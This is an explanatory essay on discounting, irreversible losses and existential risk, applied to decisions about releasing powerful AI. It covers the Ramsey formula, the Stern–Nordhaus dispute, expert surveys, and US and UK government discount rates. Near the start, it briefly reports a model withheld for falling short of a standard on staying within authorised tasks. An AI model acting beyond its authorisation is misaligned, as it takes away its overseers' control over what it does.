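# Discounting and valuing long-run and irreversible losses in decisions to deploy powerful AI

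## What discounting does and what makes a loss irreversible

Economists and governments use discounting to compare costs and benefits that fall in different years. They reduce each future sum by a set percentage for every year of waiting, then add everything up as if it fell today. Officials use the method on roads, dams and climate policy. It also applies to the choice that developers of powerful AI face with each new system, which is whether to release it now, later or never. Much of the benefit of a release comes soon, as cheaper work and faster research. Some of the possible losses would come late, and a few would be permanent. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standard for staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model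 After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Two people who agree on every forecast about an AI system can still disagree about releasing it if they weigh a late or permanent loss differently against an early gain.

### Present value

The present value of a future sum is what that sum is worth today after discounting. For a sum that arrives in t years, at a yearly discount rate r:

present value = future sum ÷ (1 + r)^t

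Resources' *Discounting the Future* explains discounting as compound interest in reverse. The $24 that Dutch explorers paid for Manhattan in 1626 would have grown to more than $40 billion by 1990 if invested at a little over 6% a year. At that rate, a promise made in 1626 to pay $40 billion in 1990 had a present value of about $24.

Take a loss of $1 million that falls 100 years from now.

| Discount rate | Divide $1 million by | Present value |
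|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 4.02 | about $249,000 |
| 3% | 19.2 | about $52,000 |
| 7% | 868 | about $1,150 |

Mercatus Center's *The Social Discount Rate* reports the same values as the table for 3% and 7%. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than two hundred, so the choice of discount rate alone can decide whether a system is released. Suppose a release brings $100,000 of benefit today and causes the $1 million loss in a century. The release passes a cost-benefit test at 3% but fails at 1.4%.

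Discounting barely reduces the value of a benefit that is delayed only briefly. At an annual rate of 3%, a $1 million benefit that arrives one year late is still worth about $971,000.

A common defence of discounting is that money saved now can grow to cover a later loss. At a return of 3% above inflation, $52,000 invested today will be worth about $1 million in a century, enough to compensate for a loss of that size. The defence fails if nobody saves the money, or if the victims lose something that money cannot replace.

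### The parts of the discount rate

Economists usually build the discount rate from a formula that carries the name of Frank Ramsey, who wrote on saving in the 1920s:

r = ρ + ηg

In *Discounting for climate change*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves derives it by imagining a planner who wants to maximize total wellbeing over time. The planner can give up a little consumption today to raise consumption later, but this increases total wellbeing only if the return is higher than r.

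ρ is pure time preference, the part of the discount rate that gives wellbeing less weight only because it comes later. If ρ is 1%, curing a headache next year counts 1% less than curing the same headache today. Much of the dispute over climate policy after Nicholas Stern's review, the source of the 1.4% in the table above, was about whether ρ should be zero.

The growth term, ηg, is justified by people becoming richer rather than by impatience. Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η, the curvature, measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. If η is 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much wellbeing from an extra dollar. If η is 2, that person gets a quarter as much. Growth of 2% a year makes people about 7.2 times as rich after a century, so an extra dollar then does about a seventh as much good as it does now if η is 1, and about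 a fiftieth as much if η is 2. The same reasoning applies when comparing a rich and a poor person alive today.

Greaves illustrates η with a thought experiment by the economist Anthony Atkinson. A government can move money from a person with £50,000 to a person with £20,000, but some of it is lost in the transfer. A person's η depends on how much they think can be lost before the transfer does more harm than good. Someone who sets the limit at 40% has an η of about 0.55, a limit of 60% means an η of 1, and a limit of 80% means an η between 1.7 and 1.8.

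Observed behaviour does not settle the value of η either. Greaves reports estimates of 2 to 4 from what people pay for insurance, and of 1.3 to 1.4 from British tax schedules of the late 1990s. With growth of 2%, these estimates give a growth term of anywhere from 2.6% to 8%. It is also debatable whether a government should apply the η that people reveal when they buy insurance to their descendants.

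HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British finance ministry's guidance to officials, puts pure time preference at 0.5%, curvature at 1 and growth at 2%, which gives 2.5%. It then adds 1% for catastrophic risk and arrives at 3.5%. (The Treasury's own ρ is the sum of impatience and catastrophic risk, 1.5%. In the formula above, ρ means impatience alone.)

Greaves derives the formula for marginal projects, which are changes too small to alter the path of the economy, but a powerful AI system might alter that path. It might raise g well above 2%, or it might leave people poorer than today, making g negative so that the growth term lowers the discount rate. The analyst then cannot take r from a table, because the decision itself helps to determine r. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report to HM Treasury, recommends that officials stop using a standard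 schedule of rates for the largest and longest projects and work out the effects on welfare directly.

### Money, wellbeing and the chance of no future

In *Discounting*, Geoffrey Heal distinguishes the discount rate on consumption from the discount rate on wellbeing, which economists also call utility. The full rate r applies to consumption or money, but only ρ applies to wellbeing. This is because the growth term in r corrects for richer people getting less out of an extra dollar, and amounts measured in wellbeing already account for that.

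Health is the standard example. A year of healthy life is worth no less to someone with a higher income, so HM Treasury removes the growth term and discounts health at 1.5% instead of 3.5%. A £1 million benefit 30 years from now has a present value of about £640,000 if it is a health benefit, compared with about £356,000 at the ordinary rate.

Freeman and Groom would drop the separate health rate, but they point out that another method gives nearly the same result. Officials can convert health into money year by year, raise its money value by 2% a year as incomes grow, and then discount at the full 3.5%. The error is to mix the two methods by fixing the money value of a life at today's level and then applying the full rate, which values future lives less because the people living them will be richer.

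Discounting human lives gives absurd results over long periods. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, shows that at an annual rate of 5%, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives five hundred years from now. By the same arithmetic, Christopher Columbus's life would count for more than the lives of everyone alive today.

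Even people who reject all impatience can also give less weight to a distant benefit because the future may never arrive. If a catastrophe with a yearly probability p would end everything, a benefit due in t years has a chance of (1 − p)^t of reaching anyone. At 1% a year, that chance is about 37% after a century. This risk has the same mathematical form as impatience, since both reduce the weight of future benefits by a steady percentage each year, which is why HM Treasury includes its 1% in its discount rate. That 1% covers disruption from natural disasters and includes a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to rise and fall with people's incomes, so it should not be read as a forecast of extinction.

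Most projects, such as a new railway, do not change humanity's odds of survival, so an analyst can treat p as fixed. Releasing a powerful AI system might change those odds, and the change in p would then be one of the effects of the decision. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh multiplies the wellbeing of each future year by a survival term, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. A release that raises p lowers each later year's chance of having a survival term of 1. An analyst who builds a fixed p into the discount rate leaves out that loss.

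### Putting a value on risk

The outcome of a release is uncertain, so analysts usually calculate its expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For example, a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $1 million.

Two options with the same expected payment can differ in expected wellbeing, and curvature determines by how much. Greaves compares a certain $100 with a coin toss that pays either $50 or $150. Both have an expected payment of $100, but the coin toss yields only as much expected wellbeing as a certain $87 if η is 1, or a certain $75 if η is 2, because losing $50 lowers wellbeing more than gaining $50 raises it.

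In the standard model, the single parameter η expresses aversion to risk, to inequality between people alive at the same time, and to inequality between generations. Some economists want to separate these, and AI is a clear example of why. A high η favours the present by steeply discounting the gains of rich descendants, but it also favours caution by giving extra weight to scenarios in which things go badly and people end up poor.

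When the loss is a death, governments use the value of a statistical life, which is the money value they put on preventing one expected death, inferred from what people pay for small reductions in risk. In Leigh's example of a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, the value of a statistical life is 1,000 times what a person would pay to remove the risk. The US Department of Transportation currently uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, a rise that follows prices and real incomes. At $14.2 million, removing a 1-in-10,000 risk is worth $1,420 to each person. If 10,000 people each pay that sum, they spend $14.2 million in total and prevent one death on average.

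The $14.2 million figure is not the price of any particular person's life. Few people would accept that sum in exchange for certain death, and what they pay for a safer car is weak evidence of what they would pay to avoid a 1-in-5 chance of dying. The figure is also a value for single deaths, so multiplying it by the world's population treats everyone's death as a sum of private losses and leaves out whatever else would be lost with them.

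### Four kinds of loss

A loss is irreversible if no later action can undo it, or if undoing it would not be worth the effort and expense. Irreversibility is separate from whether money can make up for the loss and whether anyone can insure against it. Four kinds of loss recur in arguments about releasing AI systems, and they differ on all three points.

*Lifelong harm to one person.* If a patient follows bad advice from a medical AI system and loses the use of her legs, doctors may be unable to reverse the injury. A court can still order the developer to pay for her care and lost earnings, but the money doesn't restore her ability to walk. Insurers routinely cover such cases because few people are severely injured in any year, so everyone else's premiums can pay for their claims.

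*Small harm spread over millions.* Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, in tests by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found a flaw in a popular mobile operating system that could let a malicious app read private data without permission. Engineers can repair such a flaw, but if criminals find it first, no one can make the stolen data private again. Paying 50 million users $10 each would cost $500 million, which a large company could afford, but hardly any of those users would sue for $10. Such losses are also harder to insure than single injuries, because one flaw can affect every policyholder on the same day.

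*Harm that locks in.* This kind of harm is largely a loss of later choices. Once a developer has published a model's files, it cannot recall the copies. A government that has used AI to entrench itself may leave its opponents no way to remove it. Leigh uses an older example from the writer Jared Diamond, whose account archaeologists have disputed. In his account, the people of Easter Island cut down their last large trees and so lost the canoes they needed for fishing offshore. Repair is often easy at the start and impossible by the end, so waiting can have an option value, which is the extra worth of keeping a choice open while information is still arriving. Victims can be compensated only if a court or government has itself escaped the harm. An insurer would need to know the date and amount of the loss, which cannot be determined when lock-in is gradual.

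*Extinction.* Leigh points out that after the wars, depressions and pandemics economists have long studied, output rebounds and the survivors rebuild. After extinction, no one is left to repair the damage, pay or receive compensation, or make an insurance claim, so prevention is the only remedy. People not yet born have the most to gain from prevention, but they cannot press for it by voting, bargaining, buying insurance or suing. The broader term existential catastrophe covers human extinction and any equally permanent destruction of humanity's prospects, so it also includes the worst cases of lock-in.

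### Whose lives count

Greaves notes that the standard discounting model takes the size of the future population as given. This assumption matters little when an analyst appraises a road, but extinction changes who will ever live. To value extinction, the analyst has to decide whether people who never come into existence have lost anything. Leigh traces the modern form of this question to the philosopher Derek Parfit.

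On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters only through its effects on people who exist now or who will exist whatever anyone decides. Extinction is then terrible for everyone it kills, but it does not also harm the people whose births it prevents.

On an impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count too, including those whose existence depends on the decision. The loss from extinction then includes both the lives of everyone alive at the time and the value of all the worthwhile lives that would have followed.

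## The Stern Review and the dispute over climate discount rates

In October 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review of climate change commissioned by the British government. He estimated that unchecked warming would do as much harm as losing at least 5% of the world's consumption every year, forever. He thought governments could avoid the worst of it for about 1% of world output a year, so he called for deep, immediate cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had built one of the first models to combine the climate and the economy, wanted modest cuts first and larger ones later. Both accepted that emissions were warming the planet and that governments should charge for them. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, attribute most of the disagreement about urgency to the discount rate.

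### One loss at two rates

Stern set pure time preference at 0.1%, curvature at 1 and long-run growth at 1.3% a year. Nordhaus set pure time preference at 1.5% and curvature at 2, which gives a discount rate of 5.5% when growth is 2%.

Stern: 0.1% + (1 × 1.3%) = 1.4%

Nordhaus: 1.5% + (2 × 2%) = 5.5%

Suppose that warming will destroy $1 trillion of property 100 years from now. At Stern's rate of 1.4%, the analyst divides by 1.014^100, or about 4.02, and gets a present value of about $249 billion. At Nordhaus's rate of 5.5%, the divisor is 1.055^100, or about 211, and the present value is about $4.7 billion. Stern's rate would therefore justify spending up to $249 billion today to prevent the loss, more than 50 times as much as Nordhaus's rate would.

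The 5.5% depends on the growth forecast. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) puts Nordhaus's long-term rate at 4.5%, which his ρ and η would give if growth were 1.5%. At that rate, the loss would have a present value of about $12.3 billion, still only a twentieth of Stern's figure.

Much of the argument that followed was about pure time preference (ρ), but η explains more of the gap. The table starts with Nordhaus's values and replaces them with Stern's one at a time.

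| Change | Discount rate | Present value of $1 trillion in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's values | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |
| Lower ρ from 1.5% to 0.1% | 4.1% | $18 billion |
| Also lower η from 2 to 1 | 2.1% | $125 billion |
| Also lower growth from 2% to 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |

Lowering ρ multiplies the present value by almost 4, and halving η multiplies it by about 7. Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, objected that Stern's case for drastic early action depended on combining a near-zero ρ with a particular assumption about how wellbeing rises with consumption, and that it would not hold under more usual values. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was also sceptical of the low rate, but thought economists were much less sure than they admitted about which rate was right.

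Stern and Nordhaus also reached different carbon prices. Stern estimated that each extra tonne of carbon dioxide did about $85 of damage if emissions continued unchecked, and about $25 to $30 along the lower-emissions path he recommended. Nordhaus's 2007 modelling gave an optimal price for 2015 of about $35 per tonne of carbon, which is less than $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide (a tonne of carbon makes about 3.67 tonnes of the gas), and the price rose through the century. When he used Stern's ρ and η in his own model without changing the climate science, the 2015 price rose roughly tenfold.

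### Why the date alone might not matter

Economists argued for a ρ near zero long before the debate over climate policy. In 1928 Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to count later enjoyments for less than earlier ones. Drupp and colleagues list Arthur Pigou and Roy Harrod among the economists who agreed with him. Pigou thought people undervalue their own future pleasures because they see them as if through a bad telescope. If that is a mistake, a government has no reason to repeat it when valuing future welfare.

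Derek Parfit gave the argument its best-known example. Someone leaves broken glass in a wood, and a child steps on it a hundred years later. The cut hurts as much as it would hurt a child today. Nobody would say an injury matters less because it happens a hundred miles away, and Parfit saw no reason to treat distance in time differently.

Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen also examined the usual reasons for discounting: later people may be richer, a forecast may be wrong, money can earn interest, and a generation can only be asked to give up so much. They accepted that several of these matter. But none of them is the passage of time itself, and none grows at a steady percentage each year. For example, a forecast about next year's election may be less certain than one about the half-life of plutonium in the year 3000. They advised counting each reason where it applies, according to its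 actual size, instead of using a discount for time to represent them all.

John Broome, a philosopher who trained as an economist, distinguished discounting goods from discounting wellbeing. Goods delivered later are cheaper, since a farmer who wants a tonne of wheat in ten years can plant a smaller amount today, so it makes sense to discount the wheat. But a person's wellbeing can't be grown from a smaller amount of someone else's, so the lower price of later goods is no evidence that later people count for less.

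Leigh used a rate of 5% to compare one life today with 8 billion in five hundred years, but a much smaller ρ gives similar results over longer periods. In an example from *The discount rate is not zero*, a 2022 Effective Altruism Forum essay, a rate of 1% makes the welfare of a million people 1,500 years from now count for less than a third of one person's today.

Some economists, including one whom Nesje and colleagues quote, would defer to people's own preferences on discounting, and most people are impatient. This approach works better for choices within a single life than for choices that affect later generations. A woman who takes a smaller treat today over a larger one next month bears the loss herself, but a government that discounts the next century passes the loss to other people.

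### The chance that nobody will be there

Stern set ρ at 0.1% a year, solely to allow for the chance that humanity will not survive to enjoy the benefits. The chance of surviving a century at that rate is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so his figure implies an almost one in ten chance of extinction every hundred years.

The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the current century at about one in six, or 0.18% a year. Replacing Stern's estimate of extinction risk with Ord's would raise Stern's discount rate from 1.4% to only about 1.5%. Extinction risk alone cannot justify Nordhaus's ρ of 1.5%, because an annual risk that high would mean a 78% chance of extinction within a century, so some of his ρ has to be impatience.

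Nesje and colleagues found that extinction risk was the most common reason for a ρ above zero among both economists and philosophers. One economist suggested 0.2%.

Whether extinction risk persists matters a great deal over millennia. *The discount rate is not zero* argues that it will, because old dangers linger, people keep inventing new ones, and dangerous technology keeps getting cheaper. The essay assumes a risky century, another century in which the risk declines, and then a permanent risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. On those assumptions, humanity can expect to last another 8,200 years, with about a trillion people still to be born. That is far fewer than in most estimates of humanity's potential, and the essay concludes that people who worry about the far future overrate preventing extinction compared with saving lives now.

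A commenter on the essay replied that the risk could fall to nearly zero within a few centuries, once societies have cheap pathogen detection, settlements off the Earth and well-behaved AI systems that can stop dangerous ones. Even a 50% chance of reaching such a safe state would give people in the very distant future close to a 50% chance of existing, so their weight would level off instead of shrinking towards zero. The essay's short horizon therefore requires near-certainty that no safe state is possible. Another participant doubted that friendly AI could hold off hostile AI so reliably, and thought this danger alone might carry a risk of 1% to 5% a century.

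The reply seems right about the structure of the problem, because when a long-run risk is uncertain, the low estimates of it count for more as time goes on. Governments have used similar reasoning to justify discount rates that fall over time. The reply does not settle how likely the safe state is, and the participants offered little more than judgement on that.

### The appeal to observed returns

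Economists call Stern's approach prescriptive because he chose ρ and η on ethical grounds. Nordhaus took a descriptive approach, choosing values that made his model reproduce people's actual investment returns and savings. In his 2007 review, he compared Stern's approach to "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire", meaning that a few officials were imposing their own ethics on everybody else.

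Nordhaus also argued that if a society can earn 5.5% a year on ordinary investments, a climate project that returns 1.4% is a poor way to help future people. They would be better off if the present generation built factories and laboratories instead and left them the proceeds.

A discount rate based on market returns depends heavily on which return the analyst uses. Drupp and colleagues report that between 1900 and 2016, returns worldwide averaged about 0.8% a year after inflation on short-term government debt and 1.8% on government bonds. Shares and business capital earned more, partly because investors want compensation for risk. The higher rate is appropriate for a climate policy that pays off mostly when the economy is doing well. If the policy helps most if growth fails, it works like insurance, and even the bond rate may be too high.

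Suppose a government sets aside $4.7 billion to cover the $1 trillion loss and earns the bond return instead of 5.5%. After 100 years the fund holds about $28 billion, less than 3% of the loss.

Market returns have another weakness as a guide to fairness between generations. They come from trades among living people with money, most of whom are planning for their own old age or for their children, and people born in 2150 have no part in those trades. Analysts need to know what an investment today would earn, but a 5% return does not show how much weight the wellbeing of future people should get.

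One of the philosophers whom Nesje and colleagues surveyed thought that changing the social discount rate was the wrong way to account for lost investment returns. The alternative is to count them as a cost. If a climate project displaces private investment that would have paid $10 billion in 2060, the analyst enters a $10 billion cost in 2060 and discounts it like any other cost. This method keeps Nordhaus's comparison of investments, and ρ can stay near zero.

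### What a near-zero rate asks people to save

If future people count as much as present ones and investment makes the future richer, the present generation should perhaps save almost everything. The economists Tjalling Koopmans and Kenneth Arrow took this to be a serious objection to setting ρ, the rate of pure time preference, to zero. Partha Dasgupta, also an economist, later raised it against Stern.

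The simplest version of the calculation assumes that capital always earns the same return, r, and that capital is the only source of growth. If people save a share s of their income, consumption then grows by g = s × r a year. Putting this into r = ρ + ηg and solving for s gives the best share to save:

s = (r − ρ) ÷ (η × r)

With a return of 4% and Stern's values for ρ and η, the optimal saving rate is 3.9 ÷ 4, or 97.5% of income. This is implausibly high, since it would leave people today only 2.5% to live on. With Nordhaus's values and the same return, the optimal rate is about 31%.

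The 97.5% savings rate results mostly from the simple model's assumptions about growth. In that model, extra capital never becomes less productive, so there is always more to gain by saving. In standard growth models, returns fall as capital accumulates, and technology improves whether or not people save more. If capital earns 30% of national income and depreciates by 5% a year, the best savings rate in such a model with Stern's parameters is a little under 30%, including what is needed to replace worn-out capital. Many rich countries save less than this, but some countries have saved considerably more.

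Raising η, the curvature parameter, from 1 to 2 also cuts the savings rate in the simple model, from 97.5% to about 49% with ρ still at 0.1%. This is a more natural fix than raising ρ, because the complaint was that poor people today would give up too much for richer people later, and η measures that concern. Dasgupta thought Stern's η was too low. Someone who accepts Stern's ρ can still agree with Dasgupta about η, and will then get a discount rate well above 1.4%.

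Parfit, in a different reply, accepted that morality may limit how much one generation has to give up, but thought the limit should be stated openly. Parents who refuse to give their whole income to famine relief do not usually claim that a starving stranger's pain counts for less.

Koopmans also had a mathematical objection. He proved in 1960 that anyone who ranks endless futures by a few plausible rules must show some impatience. Without impatience, the total wellbeing of an endless future can be infinite, and the analyst can't compare one such future with another. A small chance of extinction removes this difficulty too. At 0.1% a year, the expected wellbeing from an endless run of equally good years is finite, about 1,000 years' worth.

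### Obligations to people near us

In *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, Beckerman and Hepburn (2007) object that Stern ignored agent-relative ethics, the view that what a person ought to do depends partly on who they are and whom they are tied to. Most people think, for example, that parents may feed their own child before a stranger's. They trace the idea to David Hume and think it probably matches public attitudes around the world better than strict impartiality does. If the present generation has closer ties to its children than to people in 2300, it may have good reason for a positive ρ.

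Philosophers have since developed the idea. Andreas Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive δ?* (2022), where δ stands for ρ, examines whether partiality between generations could justify pure time preference. He answers some of Parfit's objections and finds several limits to the approach, but argues that these limits mostly do not apply when the decision concerns the whole global community. Harry Lloyd goes further, holding that nearness in time strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. He compares this with the special obligations that many philosophers already accept.

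Partiality does not fit a constant yearly rate very well. At 1.5% a year, people living 300 years from now count for little more than 1% as much as people living today. Yet hardly anyone would give a stranger in another country as little as 1% of the weight they give a neighbour. Ties weaken quickly over the first few generations and then change little, since descendants ten and twenty generations away are equally strangers. One philosopher in the survey by Nesje and colleagues drew on the Confucian idea of graded love to propose a similar pattern, in which ρ starts above zero and declines to zero within a few generations.

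The argument is weaker still when the decision would cause harm. A father may pay for his daughter's education rather than a stranger's, but he may not raise the money by dumping poison in the stranger's well. For this reason, another philosopher in the survey used a ρ of zero for wrongful harm to future generations and put climate change in that category. A developer that releases a dangerous AI system would also be imposing a risk on later people, not merely choosing to benefit its contemporaries instead of them.

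Partiality therefore supports some preference for the near future when people decide how to share benefits, but it gives much less support to Nordhaus's 1.5% as a permanent discount rate on damage.

### Money for richer people and lives lost

The arguments so far have mostly concerned ρ, but the growth term accounts for more of the discount rate, contributing 1.3 points of Stern's 1.4% and 4 points of Nordhaus's 5.5%. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argues that the growth term should not be used to value an existential catastrophe.

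Ord leaves out the growth term for much the same reason HM Treasury does when it discounts health, which is that people lose no less by dying when they are rich. If anything, Ord notes, they lose more, because they had better lives ahead of them. Without the growth term, the discount rate includes only ρ and an appropriate allowance for the chance that nobody will be alive by then.

The difference is large. Suppose that a decision today will cause a million deaths in 100 years.

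| | Deaths today with equal weight, using the full rate | Deaths today with equal weight, using ρ alone |
|---|---|---|
| Stern | 249,000 | 905,000 |
| Nordhaus | 4,700 | 226,000 |

At the full discount rates, Stern gives the deaths in 2126 more than 50 times as much weight as Nordhaus does, but only 4 times as much with ρ alone. Most of the gap comes from discounting money for richer descendants, and that part disappears when the loss is measured in lives. The remaining dispute is about impatience, where Nordhaus's position is weakest, because neither market returns nor extinction risk is a good reason to count a death in 2126 as less than a quarter of a death today.

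Ord's argument also applies to benefits. If an AI system would speed up medical research and save lives decades from now, the analyst should not apply the growth term to those lives. The term does apply to cheaper consumer goods for people in 2080, who will probably be richer and need the goods less. A release that mainly offers later material comfort and carries some risk of mass death therefore looks worse when the analyst discounts this way than when the analyst applies a single rate to everything.

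### What economists and philosophers recommend

To find out what economists other than Stern and Nordhaus thought, Drupp and colleagues searched leading economics journals for people who had published on social discounting since 2000. They found 627 and emailed them a short questionnaire in 2014, asking for average values around the world over more than 100 years. They used 197 responses, 185 of which contained numbers.

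| | Median | Mean | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (ρ) | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0% and 8% |
| Curvature (η) | 1 | 1.35 | 0 and 5 |
| Growth (g) | 1.6% | 1.7% | −2% and 5% |
| Risk-free interest rate | 2% | 2.38% | 0% and 6% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2% | 2.27% | 0% and 10% |

At the median rate of 2%, the $1 trillion loss has a present value of about $138 billion, a little over half of Stern's figure and about 29 times Nordhaus's. The median lowest and highest rates that the economists would be comfortable recommending were 1% and 3.5%. Stern's 1.4% is within that range, while 4.5% and 5.5% are above it. More than three-quarters of the economists found 2% acceptable.

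They agreed less about ρ. The most common answer was zero, and 38% gave a value between 0 and 0.1%, close to Ramsey's and Stern's values. But the median was 0.5%, which is also the British Treasury's current figure, and Drupp and colleagues therefore rejected a claim by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that experts broadly agree on a rate at or near zero.

Four-fifths of the economists wanted both ethics and market returns to influence the rate, with a median weight of 70% on ethics. Drupp and colleagues estimate that an economist who relied only on market returns would recommend a rate about 2 percentage points higher than one who relied only on ethics.

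Most of the economists did not simply add up their own components. Putting each person's ρ, η and g into the formula gives a mean rate of 3.48%, more than a point above the mean recommendation. Uncertainty about growth explains part of the difference. A cautious planner puts something aside in case the future turns out poor, and in a common extension of the formula this lowers the discount rate by

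½ × η × (η + 1) × σ²

where σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth. With an η of 2 and a σ of 4 percentage points, the reduction is about half a percentage point. Drupp and colleagues cite a global average of about 1 point, and note that a chance of sudden, lasting collapse would lower the rate further. Other economists chose lower rates because natural goods will become scarcer relative to manufactured ones.

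About 30% of the people contacted supplied numbers. Drupp and colleagues compared them with late responders and found no systematic bias in the recommended rates. The questionnaire asked about the cash flows of public projects, which limits its use for decisions about AI more than the response rate does. The economists recommended the 2% rate for discounting money, not deaths.

Economists have no special training in ethics, so the same team put the same questions to philosophers who had published on discounting. They found only 46 worldwide, of whom 29 replied and 15 gave any numbers. Some questions received as few as 10 answers. The team published the results in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and Freeman, 2023). The philosophers' mean discount rate was 2.27%, the same as the economists', and their median was slightly higher,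 at 2.4%.

The University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action* reports that 91% of the philosophers were comfortable with a rate of 2%. In the working-paper version, Nesje and colleagues describe this as all but one, so the percentage probably represents ten people out of eleven. This is weak evidence for a consensus among philosophers, especially since almost half of those who replied declined to name a rate. In their written comments, many rejected the method of adding up discounted wellbeing and preferred to think in terms of rights, duties or sustainability, which may explain why they named no rate. One said that the search for a rate should be a matter of political deliberation.

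The two groups also reached similar discount rates with different values of ρ and η. The philosophers' median ρ was zero, against 0.5% for the economists, but their median η was higher, at 1.3 against 1. A lower ρ reduces the discount rate and a higher η raises it, so the differences roughly cancel out. Nesje and colleagues tested this in an updated version of Nordhaus's climate model, using the median values from people who answered both questions. These were a ρ of 0.075% and an η of 1.25 for philosophers, and 0.5% and 1 for economists. With either pair, the model produced warming of about 1.4°C by the end of the century and a 2020 carbon price of slightly more than $200 per tonne of carbon dioxide, far higher than the prices Stern and Nordhaus proposed in the 2000s.

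The differences between the philosophers' and economists' values cancel out only for money. With growth of 2%, the philosophers' values give a discount rate of 2.6% and the economists' give 2.5%. Only ρ applies to deaths, so a million deaths in 100 years have the same weight as 928,000 deaths today under the philosophers' values and 607,000 under the economists'.

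## How governments set discount rates for distant harms

Officials regularly appraise new rules and projects and have to treat them consistently, so finance ministries publish a standard discount rate without waiting for economists and philosophers to agree on ρ and η. The United States lowered its rate in 2023 and reversed the change in 2025. Britain lowered its rate in October 2026.

### Circular A-4

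American agencies follow Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews major regulations. The 2003 edition requires them to discount a rule's costs and benefits once at 3% and once at 7%. The 7% rate is meant for rules that mainly displace investment, and OMB based it on the average pre-tax return on private capital. The 3% rate is meant for rules that mainly reduce people's consumption, and OMB based it on the inflation-adjusted yield of long-term government debt over the previous thirty years. When a rule affects later generations, an agency may add a third calculation at a lower positive rate.

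In 2023, OMB replaced its 3% and 7% rates with a 2% rate that falls slightly for effects in the distant future. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell describes the method as almost identical to the one behind the old 3%, with newer numbers. OMB also switched to a different data series and inflation index, but both changes raised the estimate, so the drop to 2% came from lower interest rates. Instead of using 7% to allow for displaced investment, OMB asked agencies to count the lost returns as a cost, much as one of the philosophers surveyed by Nesje and colleagues had suggested. Cordes, one of OMB's eight peer reviewers, thought a revision was justified, with some caveats (*Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, 2026).

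According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new edition applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025. OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 edition, as President Trump had ordered in Executive Order 14192. As a result, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) instructed its staff to return to the older rates, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. In March 2026, OMB updated a separate set of rates for comparing the costs of federal programmes, but its *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) excludes regulatory analysis. Agencies writing regulations are therefore back to rates of 3% and 7%, which are based on data from before 2003.

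Going back from a 2% discount rate to the 2003 rates cut the present value of a loss 100 years away by about 62% at the lower of those rates and by more than 99% at the higher.

### The price of a tonne of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the monetary value of the damage that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide does over the centuries it affects the climate. To estimate it, analysts run a model of the economy and the climate to the year 2300, then run it again with slightly higher emissions. They take the difference in damage for each year, discount it, and add up the results. Much of the damage comes late, so the estimate depends heavily on the discount rate.

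In 2023, the EPA published estimates for a tonne emitted in 2020.

| Discount rate in the near term | Social cost per tonne of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | about $120 |
| 2% | about $190 |
| 1.5% | about $340 |

A rule on power stations that cuts emissions at a cost of $150 a tonne would pass a cost-benefit test at a 2% discount rate but fail at 2.5%, using the same climate science. For its central estimate, the EPA used ρ = 0.2% and η = 1.24, and let the discount rate vary with growth. When growth is slow, the rate is low and later damage counts for more.

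The government's previous central figure was $51, at a 3% discount rate. Better climate and damage models explain some of the increase to $190, but the lower discount rate contributed more. Rennert and colleagues used much of the same modeling in a 2022 study in *Nature* and estimated $80 at 3% and $185 at 2%.

In January 2025, President Trump disbanded the group of agencies that had set a common figure for the damage from a tonne of carbon, and asked the EPA to consider abandoning the calculation. That May, OMB told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law requires it. Most federal appraisals now leave this damage out, which in effect values it at zero. Any discount rate, even 7%, would give it a higher value.

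### Why an uncertain rate falls with time

The 2023 circular and the British schedule both used lower rates for later years. The main reason is uncertainty about the rate itself.

Suppose an agency thinks the right discount rate for the coming centuries is either 1% or 7%, with equal chances, and wants to know the average present value of a $1 million loss in 100 years. The present value is about $370,000 at 1% and about $1,150 at 7%, so the average is about $185,000. Discounting at the average rate, 4%, would give only about $20,000. A single rate of 1.7% gives $185,000, so 1.7% is the effective rate over a century.

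| Years until the $1 million loss | Present value at 1% | Present value at 7% | Average | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $990,000 | $935,000 | $962,000 | 3.9% |
| 10 | $905,000 | $508,000 | $707,000 | 3.5% |
| 50 | $608,000 | $34,000 | $321,000 | 2.3% |
| 100 | $370,000 | $1,150 | $185,000 | 1.7% |
| 500 | $6,900 | almost nothing | $3,450 | 1.1% |

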